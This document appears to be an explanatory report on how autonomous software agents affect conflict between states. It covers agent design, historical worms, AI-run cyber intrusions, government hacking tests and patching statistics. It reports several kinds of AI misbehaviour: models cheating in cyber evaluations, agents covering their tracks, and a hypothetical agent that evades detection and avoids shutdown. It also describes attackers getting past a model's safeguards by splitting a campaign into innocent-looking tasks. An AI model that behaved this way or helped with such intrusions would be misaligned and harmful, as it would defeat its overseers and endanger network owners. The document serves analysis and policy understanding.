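# Software agents and international security: how autonomous systems without a body may affect conflict between states

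## What is a non-physical autonomous system, and why does it matter for security?

A non-physical autonomous system has no body and acts only through computers, networks and information. One example is a program that searches a network for weak points and repairs them by itself. Most of the systems that now concern governments are software agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing their own actions and using digital tools such as a web browser or a command line. Robots and drones also run on software, but they sense and act in the physical world. Vignard, in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, treats this as the main difference between the two kinds of system, although UN diplomats have dealt with them in separate forums.

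International security means protecting states and their people from war, coercion and other serious harm from abroad. States already use computer networks to spy on and sabotage each other, influence each other's publics and plan military operations. For most of the time that states have done this, people carried out the skilled steps. A software agent can take over some of those steps, which affects how many operations a state can run at once and how closely anyone supervises them.

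### Autonomy and agency

Autonomy is the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Agency is the capacity to pursue goals, which includes how much the system can do, how complicated its goals can be and how well it adapts when conditions change. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other, though writers often use the two words interchangeably. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may run in the background all day and process large volumes of sums without supervision, so it has high autonomy but little agency. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask for its user's view before continuing has more agency and less autonomy.

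Scholars disagree about how autonomy relates to agency. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, treat autonomy as a precondition of agency, which also depends on adaptability and on the complexity of the goal and the environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as one of four dimensions of an agent, alongside efficacy (roughly, its power to affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that autonomy and goal-directedness are not enough to define agency, and that autonomy itself has several dimensions and cannot be placed on a single scale.

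*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a stricter test from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, under which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own perceptions and learning. By that test, some of the most damaging programs ever released had almost no autonomy. For states, though, whether a person approved an action usually matters more than where the program's knowledge came from, so the first definition is more useful in this field.

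### How a software agent works

In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison defined an agent as a language model with tools, running in a bounded loop to achieve a goal. A person or another model can set the goal.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses an example to explain the loop of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces a piece of software. The harness, the program around the model, combines this goal with standing instructions, a list of tools, and rules on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission. It then sends all this text over the network to the model.

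The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool. Here it first requests a command that displays the README. The model cannot open the file itself, so the harness runs the command and sends the file's contents back along with all the earlier text. The model can then request an edit and, if the result shows that the edit failed, try something else. The loop ends when the model returns a final message such as "I added a diagram". If the user replies that the diagram is missing something, the loop starts again with the whole earlier exchange attached.

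In this design, the agent's memory is mostly that growing text. Codex resends the history at each step, so the server does not need to keep it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent may call tools hundreds of times for one request, so Codex condenses the history when it grows too long. Feedback is the output of each tool. Memory and feedback together let the agent recover from a failed step without help, which a chatbot that answers once cannot do. With other tools and another goal, the same loop can test a network's defences or run a set of social media accounts.

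The harness is also where people set the degree of supervision, for which military writers use three phrases:

- **Human in the loop:** the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Codex would ask before changing the README.
- **Human on the loop:** the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** nobody supervises in real time, though somebody still chose the goal and the limits. The user might leave Codex running overnight.

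Feng and colleagues use a finer scale, which classes the user as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that developers can choose the level deliberately, whatever the agent's capability, but that level is harder to keep to in a network under attack, where waiting for approval may mean losing. Vignard observed in 2017 that automated responses to network threats were already too fast for humans to observe or control in real time. A person who formally supervises such a system may have no practical chance to intervene.

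### Three uses between states

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage a target. A software agent that carries one out without real-time human control is an autonomous cyber capability. Cyber operations are already becoming more autonomous. Rickli and Knappe cite a November 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic that Chinese actors had used agents in an espionage campaign against 30 organisations.

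An influence operation is an organised, usually covert attempt to change what people in another society believe or do. Agents can combine tasks that used to need a staff, such as profiling an audience from its social media posts, writing material to suit it, spreading that material across platforms and adjusting to the response.

Decision-support systems gather information, recommend options or rank targets for human decision-makers. In the US military's Thunderforge project, for which Scale AI won a contract in March 2025, agents are to simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action. Such a system may never touch an adversary's network, but it can affect a conflict through the commander who accepts or rejects its advice. A person is in the loop by definition, but it is harder to determine how thoroughly that person checks the advice.

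### Comparison with an armed drone

Most public debate about autonomy in war concerns physical weapons. An armed drone is a convenient comparison for a software agent because neither requires its operator to go to the target.

| | Software agent | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Copying cost | Almost nothing for the program, though every running copy uses computing power | A new airframe, engine, sensors and warhead |
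| Speed | Can act within seconds of a command | Has to fly to the target |
| Distance | Matters little if a network reaches the target | Fuel or battery sets the range |
| Visibility | Can stay hidden for months or years | Radar, cameras and witnesses may pick it up, and wreckage remains |
| Losses | Deleting one copy costs the operator little, but discovery may expose the method | The operator loses the aircraft, though no pilot |
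| Supply | Computing power, a model, credentials and usable software flaws | Factories, parts, munitions and crews |

Cheap drones have narrowed some of these gaps. Rickli and Knappe cite an estimate that Ukraine's Operation Spider Web, a drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, did about seven billion dollars of damage, at least 50,000 times the operation's cost. But people still had to build and transport each drone. The US Replicator Initiative of 2023 aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within 24 months but missed its deadline.

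If a program relies on a flaw in other software, the maker of that software can make every copy of the program useless by fixing the flaw, whereas a drone design that works one day will probably work the next. Copying a program is cheap, but developing the first copy may take months of expert work and detailed knowledge of one target.

An agent has no body, but it depends on resources that have a location and an owner. Computing power is the most visible. According to Rickli and Knappe, only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI in 2025, with almost none in Africa or South America. The agent also needs a model. Its operators may rent one from a company, which can watch for misuse and close the account. They may instead use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Access credentials, such as passwords and digital keys,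 determine which systems the agent can enter and what it may do there.

Finally, an agent like Codex uses a network connection at every step to reach its model. Defenders can interrupt the agent at this connection, which also limits where agents can work. Many industrial plants keep their most important computers off the internet. An agent that depends on a remote model would stall there unless its operators could install a model inside the plant. Stuxnet, the best-known case of sabotage by software, reached such machines because its makers had written everything it needed into the program.

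### Four earlier cases

Programs that act on networks without supervision are much older than language models. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that runs independently and copies itself to other machines. According to the Second Circuit's judgment in his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor network security was. He chose in advance the four ways the worm could enter a computer, and it then found machines, broke in and spread with no further instruction from him.

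The worm got out of control because of a rule that Morris had also set beforehand. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and give the worm away, so the worm checked for an existing copy first. Morris feared that administrators would fake a positive answer, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the check would occur, and copies piled up until machines crashed. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the clogged network delayed them until it was too late. The worm had great autonomy and little agency, and one misjudged number was enough for it to disrupt thousands of machines. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003) gives estimates of 3,000 to 6,000 affected machines, or 5 to 10 per cent of the internet.

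Stuxnet came to light in 2010. The fullest version of Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, published in February 2011, describes a worm that spread by itself through local networks and removable drives, searched for one kind of industrial control system, and altered its controllers while hiding the changes from the operators. People had chosen the target and the form of sabotage and written both into the program, but the worm made its way to the target automatically, so Farwell and Rohozinski (2011) called it "quasi-autonomous". Stuxnet would count as less autonomous under Russell and Norvig's test, because nearly all of its knowledge came from its designers.

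Symantec guessed that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers six months, with a copy of the plant's equipment to test on. Brookings' *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2018) reports that Stuxnet is widely credited with slowing Iran's progress towards a nuclear weapon. Stuxnet also shows how long software can stay hidden, since Symantec later identified a version that was in circulation by November 2007. This early version spread much less aggressively than its successors, which had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, about 40 per cent of them outside Iran. The later versions used four zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker exploits before the software's maker knows of them or has issued a fix. Microsoft fixed two of these within three months of the first public report.

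NotPetya, released in June 2017, was less selective than Stuxnet. Its operators hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and did little other targeting. Once inside a network, the program collected passwords, copied itself from machine to machine and made data unusable without further instructions. It displayed a ransom demand, but payment could not restore the files. It spread abroad through the internal networks of companies with offices in Ukraine, including the Danish shipping group Maersk. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House put the damage in the billions of dollars.

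In August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which seven automated systems competed on a closed network. The systems had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, patch their own copies and exploit the same flaws in their opponents' copies, all in seconds, where people usually took months. DARPA had written the flawed programs and set the rules, and the teams had built their systems' methods and strategies in advance, but nobody could intervene during play. The winner, Mayhem, found and used flaws that its designers had not known about, which none of the worms had done. A modern software agent can do this on the open networks where the worms ran.

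### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states, especially nuclear ones, see no gain in striking first. As long as each side expects to keep enough weapons and working communications to retaliate, neither has much reason to attack. Software could upset this stability without destroying any missiles. A government that found an intruder in its warning or command networks might fear that it would soon be unable to retaliate, and might act while it still could. Rickli and Knappe expect shorter decision times and reduced human control to harm strategic stability, though they leave open whether agents will favour attack or defence.

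An automatic reply to an attack can hit the wrong target. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, alleged that an agency programme called MonsterMind might strike back instantly at the source of an incoming attack. In an interview that Vignard cites, he warned that an error could lead to an accidental war. Such an error could happen even if the system worked as designed. Morris released his worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to disguise where it came from, so a system that struck back at the apparent source would have hit the institute instead of his own university.

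## How much of a cyber operation can software agents carry out alone?

By December 2026, software agents could do most of the technical work of breaking into a network without human help, at least when nobody was actively defending it. In the best-documented real campaign, people still chose the targets. It is less clear whether an agent can hide from an alert security team, because the hardest public tests have not included such a team.

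### The stages of an operation

Suppose an intelligence service wants to read a foreign ministry's emails. It first chooses the target and studies the ministry's staff, suppliers and public websites. It then gets in, often through a software flaw or a stolen password. The first computer it reaches probably does not hold the emails, so the service has to move through the network, gathering more passwords and permissions on the way. When it reaches the mail server, it copies the messages. A saboteur would instead delete data or stop machines. The service also has to stay hidden throughout, because the ministry will lock it out as soon as it notices.

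Attackers use AI unevenly across these stages. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Users of 69 per cent of these accounts had Anthropic's model, Claude, help them develop tools, mostly malicious software. Users of only 6.5 per cent used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

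These figures measure use, which can differ from ability. Some of the users may never have got into a network. Anthropic could see only what people did with its own models, and it selected accounts for which it had enough detail. Between the first and second six months of the year, requests for help with building tools fell by 12 per cent, while requests for help with listing the accounts on a network, which usually means the intruder is already inside, rose by 8.9 per cent.

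**Choosing a target** involves research, which agents do well, and deciding whom to attack, which people still mostly do themselves. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), a quarterly report on attackers' use of AI, describes how attackers use models to map the departments and suppliers of large companies and learn which employees are worth deceiving.

**Getting in** is probably where agents have improved most. The same edition describes the first zero-day exploit (a program or method that takes advantage of a flaw) that Google believes attackers developed with AI. A criminal group planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login check, because the program's developer had written in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Ordinary scanning tools tend to miss such mistakes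 because they look mainly for crashes and unsafe inputs. A language model can find them by comparing what the developer intended with what the code does. Google adds that models still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large organisations.

Flaws that are already public are even easier to exploit. A software maker's fix reveals where the flaw was, and many users take days or weeks to install the fix. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, gives the example of two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers. Security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the disclosure. Four days after the disclosure, attackers who had probably also used language models to build their exploits hit hundreds of organisations.

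**Moving through the network** was the rarest use in Anthropic's data, but agents now do it well in tests. In one of the PaperCut intrusions, the attackers gained administrator rights over the whole network within minutes of breaking in, but it is unclear whether an agent or a person carried out those later steps.

The difficulty of **acting** depends on the aim. An agent can copy files and check for itself that the copies arrived. Damaging industrial machinery requires knowledge of the particular plant, which is why Stuxnet's makers needed a replica of the equipment to test on.

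**Staying hidden** seems to be the weakest stage. According to Riley, Google found that agents running without restrictions leave a noisy trail that makes them easier to detect. That may not matter to a thief who needs the network for an afternoon, but it would matter to an intelligence service that wants to read a ministry's email for years. In the study by Guru and colleagues, 84 per cent of the accounts used Claude for some form of evasion, but much of that work involved disguising malicious files rather than avoiding notice inside a network.

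### Cases outside the laboratory

The first detailed case became public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used the programming agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

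According to the security company Salience Cyber, the group's members chose the targets and designed a framework around the model, and Claude Code then surveyed the targets' networks largely by itself. The group got past the model's safeguards by breaking the campaign into thousands of tasks that each looked innocent, according to SmartBrief's *The agentic shift*. The framework connected the agent to ordinary security-testing tools, so it could run commands and read the results in the same kind of loop that Codex uses. Guru and colleagues report that the agent exploited flaws, moved between computers, extracted data and decided which data to collect.

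The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent measures the agent's share of the labour. People still chose the targets, the decision that matters most to other states, and had to correct the model's fabrications, as Control Risks' *The agentic shift* notes. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets, though these included government bodies and critical infrastructure in several countries. The group also depended on accounts with Anthropic, which closed them over ten days.

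Guru and colleagues found that this group used 30 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and that dozens of less dangerous accounts used a similar range. The group still received the highest possible risk score, 100, because it had chained the techniques so that the agent could go from one to the next. The catalogue has no entry for this kind of chaining, so an investigator who only counts techniques could mistake a largely automated campaign for an ordinary one.

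In May 2026, Google reported that a suspected Chinese group had used two agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. One tool kept a lasting record of what it learned about the target and used that record to decide which program to run next. The other searched for flaws and checked that they were real. Google described the search for a way in, but its account does not establish how far the group got afterwards.

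Google's September report described a faster operation from the second quarter of the year. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, a financially motivated criminal used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and launch a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. The attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and run the agents there. CyberInsider adds that the agents took their instructions from text files. They managed the scans, resolved errors and changed their network addresses without constant human input, though a person still supplied the prompt and the instructions. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, Google said at the time that it had not seen an attack that was autonomous from beginning to end.

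An operation against Japan in October divided the work further. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports an analysis by the security firm TrendAI of three servers that attackers had left exposed. On the first server, an open-source tool called CyberStrikeAI had split an operation among 44 agents, which did everything from surveying targets to stealing data and writing reports. They could also produce fake login pages in Japanese. In a short period, the tool tested the defences of at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format.

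The other two servers belonged to operations in which AI played a smaller part. In one, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan faster and develop tools. In the other, an experienced operator used AI only to write tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October. TrendAI found no evidence that the three operations shared an operator.

The comparison shows that more automation does not necessarily mean more damage. For the 19 organisations, TrendAI describes "validation activity", which means checking whether a weakness is real. The clearest theft came from the second operation, which was led by a person. It took land records, passwords and email data from a server that still had its default login. TrendAI concluded that for attackers with AI "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", although they can now try thousands at once.

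### "No human in the loop"

On 16 November 2026, Google announced that this had changed. Its report describes a system that its analysts found on an exposed server and named exploit_agent. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the system continuously compared the code of widely used web software before and after each fix to work out what the flaw had been. It then drafted an exploit and ran it against computers whose owners had not yet installed the fix. Several agents shared the work, using both commercial language models and models that ran on the attackers' own machines.

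The attack reached real victims. The server held stolen data, much of it apparently from French media, entertainment and education websites. It also held scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing backdoors. One script removed rival attackers' backdoors. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

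Google attributed the system to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but named no group or state. A comment in Russian is weak evidence of a government's involvement, since many criminals speak Russian and anyone can write a misleading comment. The noisy traces that Riley mentions also come from Google's report. Automated speed also produces many failures. After the makers of the web programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of which did not work. Google thinks AI probably wrote most of them, though it did not trace them to exploit_agent.

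Accounts of the report differ on how much of the attack was automatic. Otto writes that Google's analysts believe no person was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. In the sentence Otto quotes, however, Google claims full automation only for "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which means finding a flaw and using it to get in. The narrower claim is safer because, although scripts for later stages were on the same server, their presence alone does not show that an agent decided when to use them.

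The autonomy of exploit_agent also appears to conflict with its rating on Google's own scale of AI threats. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, reports that Google's analysts placed the threat at Stage 5, where AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The most likely explanation is that the operator decides to run the system, sets it up and then leaves it alone. Somebody had to install exploit_agent and give it access to language models, and a comment in its configuration file shows where to enter the access keys. After that, each new fix could start an attack without further instructions.

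Stage 5 may instead describe the threat in general rather than this one system. The November report also covers intrusions in which agents did only some of the steps, including one against the American aerospace sector. Under either explanation, a person started exploit_agent and could presumably have stopped it, so it was an autonomous cyber capability but not independent of its operator.

None of this establishes that a state has run such a system, though Otto reports that Google found a group linked to China building an automated framework, probably for espionage. States have more reason than criminals to keep a successful agent secret, and exploit_agent and CyberStrikeAI were discovered because their operators left servers exposed. The public record therefore probably overrepresents careless attackers.

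### Tests on simulated networks

Tests show more clearly what agents can do, because evaluators can see every step. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, builds simulated networks and asks a model to take them over without human help.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, found in early 2026 that agents could not reliably carry out long attacks. The institute's tests in April were consistent with this. An attack on its simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which experts estimated would take a person a long time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. That success rate is far from reliable, but an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one to work.

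The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished both the network and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

| Simulated network | Model | Completed runs |
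|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 12; a technical fault stopped the other |
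| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The last three results come from a harder test, which the institute published on 1 December 2026. In the earlier networks, experts had planted a sequence of weaknesses for the model to discover. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose design had passed a security review, with no planted way in, so a model had to find a route that the builders did not know about. Mayhem had found unknown flaws at the Cyber Grand Challenge ten years earlier, but in programs written for that contest.

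GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the network in every run. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports the results of the other two models. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, so the network was not simply easy to hack.

Several conditions favoured the models:

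- **Safeguards:** the institute switched off the protections that normally stop OpenAI's models from helping with attacks. A member of the public would have to get past these first. A government that trained its own model would not, so for questions about states this condition is fairly realistic.
- **Defenders:** no security team was watching or responding. Given how noisy agents have been in real networks, this is probably the most important difference from an attack on a well-protected ministry.
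- **Starting access:** a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. It is hard to tell from the success rate how much this helped.

The AI Security Institute's tests also leave out part of the first stages of an operation. Its staff explained in an earlier evaluation that the attacker starts with some access to the simulated networks. The networks also had no defensive tools, and models lost no points for setting off alerts.

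The AI Security Institute also found that a model's score rises when evaluators let it use more computing power, so a failure under a tight limit may only reflect the limit. In July, the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model completed a run before counting it as a success.

Results from real products are more mixed. The testing company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra tasks that required finding unreported flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63 per cent on easy tasks, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top category, Elite. In separate tests of whole attacks, which required the model to plan and recover from errors, the average success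 rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent.

The International AI Safety Report's conclusion is therefore out of date for undefended networks, but there is little public evidence in either direction for defended ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

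### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Ee, Rosen and colleagues use the title term for AI systems that can conduct entire multi-stage cyber campaigns without meaningful human direction. Such systems would perform at a level comparable to today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated attackers. The report also describes how an agent of this kind could sustain itself by setting up its own infrastructure, harvesting credentials, evading detection and avoiding shutdown. It might pay for this through fraud, or use other people's computers.

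No publicly documented agent meets the whole definition, though some parts of it are much closer than others.

The evidence is strongest for agents' ability to link several stages of an operation. GPT-6.2 Astra went from an initial foothold to full control of a network, and GTG-1002's agent did much of this against real organisations. Exploit_agent found and used flaws without step-by-step instructions, so it meets the requirement for autonomy, but over a shorter part of an operation.

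It is harder to judge whether agents match the best human groups. OpenAI uses a related threshold, "Critical", for its own models. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that the model had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out this level. But this threshold concerns a single attack, so a model could pass it without being able to run a campaign. Top state groups keep their access for months while defenders look for them, and neither the institute's nor Irregular's results measure whether agents can do this.

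Whether an agent meets the requirement of no meaningful human direction depends on what counts as direction. If direction means approving each step, several agents already operate without it. If it includes deciding whom to attack and why, GTG-1002's agent clearly had it. Exploit_agent is a borderline case because its operator seems to have preferred French websites, but the available flaws would have determined which ones it could enter.

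Self-sufficiency has the least evidence behind it. Agents have harvested credentials and changed their network addresses, and the OpenAI models that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 covered their tracks, according to Mancini. But these skills are different from being able to pay for an operation or survive a shutdown. GTG-1002 lost its agent's accounts when Anthropic banned them. In the second operation TrendAI analysed, the attackers did try to get large amounts of AI computing capacity cheaply by breaking into other organisations' AI services, but a person was leading the operation.

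## Do software agents help attackers more than defenders?

By late 2026, software agents had probably helped attackers more in the days between the release of a fix and its installation, but defenders more where one well-staffed company writes a program, repairs it and updates users' copies automatically. According to the 2026 figures, attacks rose much less than the number of known flaws.

### The offence-defence balance

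The offence-defence balance is how easy attack is compared with defence, given the technology of the day. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the theory in 1978 as a way to assess how likely states are to fight. If defence is easier, a state gains less by attacking and has less reason to fear that its rivals will. A common rule of thumb for war on land is that an invader needs a force three times as large as the defender's. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds no consensus among scholars that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, although many people believe they do.

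The question is hard to answer partly because the balance between attack and defense can mean several things. One approach is to compare what each side spends, but estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation vary by a factor of a million. Another is to count the damage. Financial losses have been large, while military effects have mostly been small and reversible, and neither measure includes the value of secrets stolen over many years. A small state might also gain influence by threatening a larger one's networks without attacking them. Secrecy makes all of this harder to measure, since the victims of the best operations may not know about them.

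Lohn therefore doubts that a single measure of the balance is feasible, and instead asks how AI might shift it from its current state. He collected nine arguments for each side. For example, defenders design their own networks, can monitor them and prepare to recover, while attackers choose the target, the time and the aim.

An attacker needs only one successful operation, but each operation has to get past all of a target's defences. A group that fails at one ministry can try another, but a single alarm inside a ministry may end the operation there. Agents make repeated attempts easier, but they could also let a defender investigate every alarm. Lohn concludes that AI will help each side in some respects and that no single answer covers them all.

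### From a flaw to a fix

An attacker and a defender can use the same agent to find a flaw in a program. The attacker then has to write an exploit and reach a machine that runs the program. The defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, check that the fix does not break anything else, and release it. Everyone who uses the program then has to install the fix, and a hospital or power company may want to test it on its own equipment first.

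Agents can speed up most of the attacker's steps and the first few of the defender's. Installing a fix is harder to speed up because it depends on thousands of separate organisations, some of which cannot switch off their machines when they like. Defenders can also tolerate less failure, since a fix that crashes one machine in ten is a disaster, while an exploit that fails nine times out of ten may still be useful to an attacker.

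Defenders have one lasting advantage. A correct fix stops every attacker from using the flaw on any machine that receives it, whereas an exploit has to work against each new victim. The size of this advantage depends largely on how quickly the fix reaches vulnerable machines.

Software agents could help attackers exploit a flaw before most users have installed the fix. Suppose that a software maker releases a fix on day 0, and that users patch half of the remaining unpatched machines every 30 days. The share still vulnerable on day *t* is then 2^(-*t*/30). If attackers finish an exploit on day 30, 50 per cent of the machines are still vulnerable, compared with 93 per cent if agents help them finish it by day 3.

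If defenders speed up too, and the patching half-life (the time it takes to patch half of the remaining machines) falls to 5 days, 66 per cent of machines are still open to attack on day 3. This share depends only on the ratio between the attackers' time and the half-life, so when attackers become ten times faster, the half-life has to fall from 30 days to 3 to bring the share back to 50 per cent.

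| Patching half-life | Exploit arrives | Machines still open that day | Average time a machine stays open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Day 30 | 50% | 22 days |
| 30 days | Day 3 | 93% | 40 days |
| 5 days | Day 3 | 66% | 5 days |

The last column adds up the share of machines open at each moment after the exploit arrives, which gives the average time a machine stays open, including machines already patched. This result is more hopeful for defenders. When both sides speed up, more machines are open on the day the exploit arrives than in the slow case, but they stay open for a much shorter time. The shorter time helps against a group that works through its targets by hand, but less against an automated system like exploit_agent, which could attack many machines at once with enough computing power.

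For a zero-day, the calculation starts in a worse place, because every machine is still open when the attacks begin.

### What the 2026 figures show

Security researchers give most publicly reported flaws a number in a shared register called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

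Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that people find and report. VulnCheck puts this share at about 1.4 per cent and calls it stable. If the share stays the same, doubling the number of reported flaws also doubles the number exploited. The actual rise has been slower because the share was higher before. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9 per cent for the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, the company found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws. According to The Next Web, this was 10 per cent more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45 per cent.

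The percentage of published flaws that are exploited can be misleading, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws even if the software and the attackers have not changed. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not calculate it for this reason. The number of exploited flaws is better evidence, though it depends on what the people counting can observe.

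Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026, counts exploited flaws more narrowly than VulnCheck does. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. These made up only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in that time, about a sixth of VulnCheck's share.

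| Google's monthly averages | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All exploited flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the rise in zero-days as marginal. Subtracting zero-days from the total shows that exploited flaws that were already public when attackers used them rose from roughly 2.5 to 7 a month. The sharpest growth was in high-risk flaws, with 28 exploited in 2025 and 75 in the next eight months.

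Given the patching example, this is the pattern we would expect if attackers had become faster at using published fixes to write exploits. Jonathan Greig of The Record quotes Google's researchers as saying that attackers may find it easier to use language models on patches and public announcements than to look for new zero-days. Google describes this as possible but not established. Its figures show which flaws attackers used, but usually not which tools they used to write the exploits.

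VulnCheck's data on how quickly attackers exploit published flaws are mixed. The average time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to CyberScoop. But VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). If agents had greatly sped up attacks on all kinds of flaws, that number should have risen. However, VulnCheck's list includes many flaws in small website add-ons, so the total could stay flat even if attacks on the most serious flaws increased.

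It is also unclear whether AI finds the flaws that attackers most want, though those it finds may be more dangerous on average. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. Google says this is largely because researchers point their agents at important software. But attackers have so far exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributes to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the usual rate.

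### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing, a restricted programme run by Anthropic, uses Claude models to search widely used software for flaws. The company publishes a running ledger of the results for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and often improve. Its figures for 2 November 2026 show where the work slows down:

| Stage in Anthropic's ledger | Flaws |
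|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

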